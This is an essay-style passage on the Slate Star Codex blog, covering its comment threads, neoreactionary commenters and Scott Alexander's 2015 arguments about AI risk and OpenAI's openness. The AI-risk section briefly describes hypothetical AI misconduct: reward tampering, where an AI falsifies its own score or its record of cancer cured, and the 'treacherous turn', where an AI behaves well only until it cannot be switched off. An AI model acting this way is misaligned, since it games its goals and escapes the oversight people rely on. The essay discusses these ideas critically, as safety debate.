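Admirers mostly praised the arguments. David Friedman, a prolific commenter, said the community was much of what he had liked about the blog, and that he found fewer interesting arguments on its successor. Benwave, who had started the exchange about Trump's voters, remembered the comments as "an epistemic little league", a place to practise below the level of Alexander's essays. Benwave had given up on them when they became too big to follow.

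Some exchanges in the threads were good. In the April 2016 thread, a novelist asked what a captured capital would be like two weeks after it fell, and got a detailed answer based on the crusaders' siege of Antioch. The argument about police shootings in OT35 was angrier, but parts of it were just as careful. One commenter declined to look at a paper's statistics because the rest of it was so annoying, but others examined its method. A reader called Troy doubted its finding of racial bias because of how it had handled crime rates, and 27chaos questioned whether the paper had done what Troy said. Troy went back to the text and reported that the authors had partly anticipated the objection, and 27chaos conceded that Troy had read the method correctly.

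Some people who remembered early LessWrong thought its comments had been better. The 2025 review can't settle that, because it compares the blog only with itself and assumes that the blog's comments were the best on the internet. A good comment on the blog also stayed in a thread that few people would read again, because only Alexander could publish posts there. Someone choosing posts for LessWrong's front page promoted *the fish head monk* because it expanded an idea from one of those threads. The same person favoured "taking the infinite torrent of SSC comments" and making proper posts out of it.

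Others saw the comments as proof that politics spoils discussion. Alexander's own decisions give this view some support, since he kept race and gender out of the early open threads and deleted the comments on his Trump essay. The April 2016 thread shows a less obvious problem. In a discussion of a Canadian sexual assault trial, commenters debated the motives of people who wanted easier convictions, but those people were mostly absent. One commenter wrote that many of them did not care about innocent men. A second replied that they had usually noticed a real problem, that many offenders escape, but had not thought through the remedy. A third offered a "more charitable" explanation of their impatience. These comments were close to what the comment policy required, but the nearest thing to a defence of easier convictions was a hypothetical point about error rates.

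### Neoreactionaries in the comments

The most damaging complaint about the blog was that it made neoreactionaries welcome. In the first open thread, Alexander advertised for a left-wing opponent to debate Handle, a neoreactionary he vouched for as polite and thoughtful. A reader challenged any reactionaries present to explain why monarchy had lost nearly everywhere if it was so rational, and compared them to a gambling addict asking for one more chip. A self-described old-school reactionary answered that monarchies fell once their kings stopped appealing to anything sacred. Another commenter thought governments survive by providing order and courts that people trust, and gave the Taliban's courts as an example. This commenter later read Julius Evola, the far-right Italian philosopher the reactionary had recommended, and found him "more like L Ron Hubbard than John Locke".

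Defenders could point to exchanges like this one. Some LessWrong users argued that neoreaction was new and that, if it was bad, somebody had to answer it. People who objected to the neoreactionaries' presence could reply that the blog was treating the abolition of democracy as an ordinary topic and sending readers to Evola.

Alexander knew how his links could look, and in OT14 he explained why his sidebar included the neoreactionary philosopher Nick Land. He thought anyone clever enough to follow Land would understand that a link was not an endorsement. He would not link to Steve Sailer, a writer known for his views on race, because everybody could see what Sailer was saying and Alexander could never "get away with" it. In April 2016 he sided with LambdaConf, a programming conference under pressure to drop a talk by Curtis Yarvin, who had founded neoreaction under the name Mencius Moldbug.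 In the same announcements he also recommended a socialist magazine and a fundraiser for a trans commenter trying to leave Russia.

Alexander replied to the critics most fully in his 2019 account of the Reddit thread, which by then was getting thousands of comments a week. In his reader survey, 51 percent of the thread's participants placed themselves left of centre and 49 percent right. About 14 percent viewed Trump at least somewhat favourably, compared with 40 percent of the general population, and 7 percent identified as alt-right. He also classified ten random comments and found four neutral, three left-wing and three conservative. He suspected that liberals from the San Francisco Bay Area found the thread right-wing because they had never spent time anywhere with a real right-wing presence. Aaronson, in *De-sneering my life*, called the thread "notorious" but agreed that it attracted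 the full range of political views.

These figures describe the thread's participants better than its contents. In a survey, someone who comments once counts as much as someone who comments every day. Ten comments are too few to show much, and Alexander admitted that he rarely read the thread. The figures are even weaker evidence about the blog before 2017, because Alexander said that the thread had become a separate community with its own norms and that some of its members had never heard of Slate Star Codex.

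Alexander also explained why a comment policy could not end the dispute. Moderators could easily remove spam, slurs and trolling, but a fair rule about manners gave them no reason to delete polite arguments for opinions that others found intolerable. After people harassed him over the thread, he asked the moderators to separate it from the blog's name. They and others involved voted five to four to do so, and the thread moved to a new forum, r/TheMotte.

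The criticism continued in February 2021, when the *New York Times* reported that the voices on Slate Star Codex had included white supremacists and neo-fascists. Nobody has counted how many of the blog's comments came from the far right. Neoreactionaries were rare in the 2016 survey, but a few regulars wrote more than ten thousand comments each, so a small group could have been very visible.

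## What the blog argued about AI risk

Alexander wrote about AI less often than about psychiatry or politics, but he firmly believed that AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, and that researchers should work on preventing one long before anyone could build such AI. In May 2015 he disputed a common objection that nobody who worked on AI believed this.

### The view that experts were not worried

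By then Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had publicly expressed worry about AI. None of them was an AI researcher, so several journalists asked people who were. A writer for *Popular Science* reported that researchers who had to make AI systems work at all did not fear superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than any human. Another, profiling Andrew Ng for the website Fusion, wrote that they could "practically hear him facepalming" at Musk and Hawking. Ng had built AI at Google and now worked at the Chinese search company Baidu.

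The novelist Ramez Naam asked the same question in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He quoted four researchers, including Ng and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought popular fear of AI came from confusing intelligence with autonomy. Michael Littman of Brown University thought it "simply not realistic" that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) repeated his remark on the university's computer science blog.

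Alexander replied the same month in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. When he became interested in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than internet crackpots believed in it. Once Hawking and various Oxford philosophers did, people asked for real experts. He accused Naam and the others of quoting the same few sceptics, and listed AI researchers who took the risk seriously.

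### The list

He included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists at big companies. They had to work on AI and machine learning. They also had to have taken a clear position, more than once, on a singularity in the near future or on extreme danger from superintelligence. The singularity is the point at which machines outthink people and start designing better machines. Ten living researchers met these conditions:

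| Researcher | Position in 2015 | View Alexander quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; co-author of the standard AI textbook | Very capable machines with the wrong values could end the human species |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Machines will inevitably design smarter machines, which is "incredibly dangerous" |
| Hans Moravec | Formerly Carnegie Mellon | Robots will surpass people by 2050 and become their heirs |
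| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | AI will pass human level in the mid-2020s, and the risks will start to matter then |
| Steve Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems; formerly Illinois | Advanced AI systems will develop similar drives, some of them dangerous |
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London | Superintelligence is both an existential threat and an opportunity |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | A technological explosion may come this century and make individual lives count for less |
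| Jürgen Schmidhuber | University of Lugano | Present trends lead to an intelligence explosion within decades; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta | AIs "will not be under our control", and society should prepare for that |
| Andrew Davison | Imperial College London | Superhuman AI may arrive in 20 to 30 years, with effects that are hard to foresee |

Alexander also cited two dead pioneers of computing, Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design still better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Their views show that the idea is old and respectable, but they don't show what researchers thought of it in 2015.

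Alexander's criteria were loose, because a researcher could qualify by expecting a singularity, whether or not they thought it would be bad. Moravec welcomed it. Sutton wanted laws and customs to make it go well, but seemed at ease with a future in which "conventional humans will be less important". On a strict reading, only about half of the ten (Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro and Shanahan) were warning of serious danger. Some of the evidence was second-hand, since for Moravec and Shanahan, Alexander quoted Amazon's descriptions of their books, and Shanahan's book had not come out yet.

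Even so, Russell's concern alone refutes the claim that no real expert was worried, though the list cannot show how many experts agreed with him. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, made this point about collections of quotations. They can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, but readers can't tell how opinion divides without knowing how many researchers there are and which of them get quoted.

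### When to start preparing

Alexander did not want his list to suggest that the field was sharply divided. He wrote that sceptics kept saying that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI and that anyone who wanted to ban AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both points, and so did the leaders of the AI risk movement.

Scott Alexander also argued that people worried about AI did not expect it any sooner than others did. He cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. They gave a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had become the main statement of the danger, expected human-level AI significantly later than the surveyed researchers did, as did Luke Muehlhauser, who was about to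 step down as director of MIRI.

Alexander concluded that the two camps differed over when to start preparing, though as he told it, both thought that a couple of bright people should begin work on the problem and that nobody should panic. He had some good evidence for this agreement. LeCun, asked to clarify his position, said that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for thought and precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the subject of headlines about how AI would not kill anyone, had told an interviewer that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small.

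The two camps were further apart than this suggests. LeCun had in mind ethics panels like those biologists set up before genetic engineering became common, and thought there was plenty of time. Alexander wanted technical and philosophical research on how to give an AI safe goals. Near the end of the post he admitted that serious differences remained and traced most of them to "hard takeoff", the possibility that AI might go from human level to far beyond it in days or months. Anyone who expects a slow rise can reasonably plan to deal with problems as they appear, so the disagreement about timing was partly about how the technology would behave.

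All the survey figures in the 2015 post concern dates, although Müller and Bostrom had also asked whether AI would turn out well. Alexander reported those answers on Slate Star Codex two years later, when he compared them with a new survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Grace's team had contacted 1,634 people from major AI conferences and received 352 replies.

| Expected effect on humanity | Müller and Bostrom, all | Müller and Bostrom, top 100 researchers | Grace and colleagues |
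|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| Good on balance | 28% | 40% | 25% |
| Neutral | 17% | 19% | 40% |
| Bad on balance | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 8% | 5% |

Müller and Bostrom's full sample included people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, which probably explains its higher estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Alexander had warned of this kind of sampling problem in 2015. Respondents in the two more conventional samples still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 to 8 percent, which does not match the confidence that *Popular Science* had described.

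Grace and her colleagues also came close to testing Alexander's thesis directly. They presented Russell's argument that advanced AI might end up with goals contrary to people's, and 70 percent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem. But 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 percent thought it more valuable. So Alexander was right that many researchers accepted the problem and wanted to leave it for later. They also had a reason to wait, since the median respondent gave AI only a 10 percent chance of going far beyond human level within two years of reaching it.

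The dates in the survey deserve less trust because they depended on how the question was worded. The average respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062, but when Grace and her colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2139.

### What readers objected to

Alexander's list drew 517 comments. Harald K, who was using machine learning to study music-streaming data, compared it to the surprising number of astrophysicists who believe in microbial life on Mars. He argued that optimists about such things are more likely to enter the field, so it proves little that some AI researchers believe in superintelligence. Alexander replied that people could distrust AI researchers as biased, or distrust outsiders as ignorant, but that anyone who did both had "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Steve Johnson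 answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons.

Johnson's reasoning was stronger, though Alexander fairly complained that critics kept changing which experts they would accept. Harald K's objection is also stronger against some people on the list than others. Self-selection should fill the field with people who expect AI to succeed. It is much less clear why it would produce people who think success would be dangerous, since anyone who builds AI for a living has an obvious reason to believe the opposite.

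Julie K thought AI risk resembled Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising or threatening something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. A reader called Planet replied that the comparison fails if the chance isn't tiny, and that Alexander's list was a reason to think it wasn't. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on how likely the danger is, which a list of names can't establish.

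The longest argument was about the word "intelligence". Jaskologist pointed out that nobody had a good definition of it, so nobody knew whether it could increase without limit or how useful that would be. He thought many of the nightmare scenarios were about stupid computers that had somehow acquired godlike powers. Doctor Mist replied that a definition wasn't necessary. He imagined software that screens his phone calls, with orders to put his wife through as fast as possible. Later he lets it manage his bank account, and it notices that a new fibre-optic line would save a hundredth of a second and that a certain car salesman keeps tying up the phone.

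HeelBearCub, well known to readers of the open threads, would not call such a program superintelligent. He argued that an AI that misunderstood a simple request so badly would be too stupid to be unstoppable. Doctor Mist asked him to imagine someone who rises to the top of Apple through sheer ability because they have dreamed since childhood of addressing its shareholders in Pig Latin. The ambition is mad, but achieving it takes great intelligence. The example shows that a clever agent can have a foolish goal, but it only partly answers the objection, because HeelBearCub could still reply that engineers would notice the foolishness long before anyone put the AI in charge.

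### The case for starting early

One reader of the list asked Alexander for a short version of the argument, and he expanded his answer into "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" on Slate Star Codex. He was more than 95 percent confident in each of three claims: that humanity would build human-level AI if it didn't destroy itself first, that progress would continue far past that level, and that people's survival would then depend on whether the AI shared their goals. He was only about 50 percent confident in each of the last two claims, that useful research was already possible and that people should therefore start it at once. Multiplied together, these figures give the whole argument about a one in five chance of being right. The rest of the essay defends the last two claims.

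Alexander's readers had compared AI risk research in 2015 to Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards. Alexander replied that nobody was proposing to write a conscience for a machine of 2075. He said the task was to find problems that would affect many kinds of mind, and that people had already found some.

One of the problems Alexander described is wireheading. People who can press a button to stimulate certain parts of their brain through electrodes may do so thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. Alexander recalled hearing of a program that was supposed to evolve better code but instead reset its own score to an absurdly high number. An AI that learned from rewards might likewise stop curing cancer and instead alter its record of how much cancer it had cured. He also discussed a machine that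 accepts Pascal's wager and so obeys anyone who makes a large enough threat, and one that brings about world peace by killing everybody.

He gave two answers to the suggestion that engineers could wait and fix such faults by testing. A hard takeoff might leave no time for tests. And an AI might behave well while people could switch it off, then change its methods once they couldn't, a pattern Bostrom called the treacherous turn. The examples show that some useful thinking was possible in 2015. They are weaker evidence that anyone could find solutions so early, and the comparison with Turing was mainly about solutions.

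### Competition and openness

Alexander's best-known essay on the future, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), is only partly about AI. It borrows the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for competitions that make everybody worse off. In one example, rats on a crowded island write poetry until some give it up to spend more time looking for food. Those rats outbreed the rest, and eventually no rat writes poetry, though their relative positions are much as they were before.

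He thought people had escaped the worst of this competition because they had spare resources, bodies with physical limits, and ways to coordinate, and because companies have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. Technology could remove these protections. A coffee plantation, for example, has to treat its pickers tolerably only until robots can replace them. He thought the process would end with either a superintelligence pursuing some pointless goal or, following Robin Hanson, copied human minds editing away everything that did not help them compete. The only escape he could see was to build a superintelligence that shared human values and could stop the competition for good.

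In *Moloch*, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, called the essay beautiful and disturbing and said the institute might research the idea. The blog Nintil found the essay too pessimistic because it seemed to assume that people are entirely selfish, and the outlook improves a good deal if they are only 95 percent selfish. The essay's rats would indeed lose all their poetry only under nearly perfect competition, and most companies and countries face milder competition. Alexander would reply that AI could make competition much fiercer, and Nintil's adjustment to human nature would not apply to machines.

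In December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit that planned to make its work freely available. They told the journalist Steven Levy that AIs controlled by many people would restrain the occasional bad actor better than a single powerful AI could. Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that they were worrying about who would use a superintelligence when nobody yet knew how to control one.

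Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less to do, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him. If Dr. Good publishes his results as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the tests and switch on the AI. Alexander accepted that openness would help protect against monopoly if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. If it improved quickly and was hard to control, he argued, openness would let the most careless person in the world set the pace of development.

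Alexander was much less thorough about monopoly. He trusted the government to break up any company that grew too powerful, and he would accept Google taking over the world if the alternative was extinction. Deiseach had argued under the May post that the people who owned AI were a likelier danger than the AI itself, and he doesn't really answer her in this essay. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted public opinion to turn against secret AI projects on a large scale. Hibbard also questioned the fast takeoff because of the computing power that the first human-level AI would need. If only a few organisations can afford the hardware, a rich and careless company is still a threat, but a lone Dr. Amoral with the plans is not much of one.

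### Who took notice

The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from technology, publicised both of the 2015 posts. On 24 May, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) briefly summarised the list for the institute's readers, with long quotations, and concluded that researchers agreed that hype was bad and research into the risks was good. The coverage was friendly, since Alexander had thanked people from the institute and from MIRI for help with the post. In December the institute reprinted Alexander's essay on OpenAI. By the next summer, Krakovna (2016) had cited that essay and a paper by Bostrom in *Clopen AI* as part of the debate on openness, which divided AI safety researchers too.

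The post also reached the people it was about. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces a court exhibit in which Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, emails Musk a link to the post on 2 January 2016. Hassabis wrote that openness would not solve the safety problem and that the post explained some of the more obvious objections well. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, summarised Alexander's argument accurately and replied that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup" about an hour after Hassabis's email.

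OpenAI (2024) later published Sutskever's words in its dispute with Musk, as evidence that Musk had never expected the company to give everything away. They don't prove that Alexander changed anyone's mind. Sutskever still favoured openness in the short term because it helped with recruitment, and he may have planned to drop openness later anyway. But the heads of two rival AI projects were arguing about Alexander's post within three weeks of its publication.

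### Eleven years later

In 2015 both camps agreed that human-level AI was nowhere near, which is the part of Alexander's post that has aged worst. Even the researchers Grace and her colleagues later surveyed expected, on average, that machines would need about ten years to write high school essays. In March 2024, less than seven years after Grace published the results, OpenAI described a Rhode Island healthcare provider using GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms in language a sixth-grader could read. Legg's forecast on Alexander's list looks much better. He expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s and many people not to accept that it had. People can still disagree about whether it has, for the reason Jaskologist gave.

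The hard takeoff that Alexander feared has not happened yet. His example in the essay on OpenAI was an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has solved a famous problem about prime numbers and started building a ring around the sun. Researchers have had years to study weaker systems, a chance he thought a hard takeoff would deny them. That counts in favour of the sceptics who expected a gradual rise to the present level. It doesn't settle how quickly AI might improve from here, and the warning about a treacherous turn was always about that later stage.
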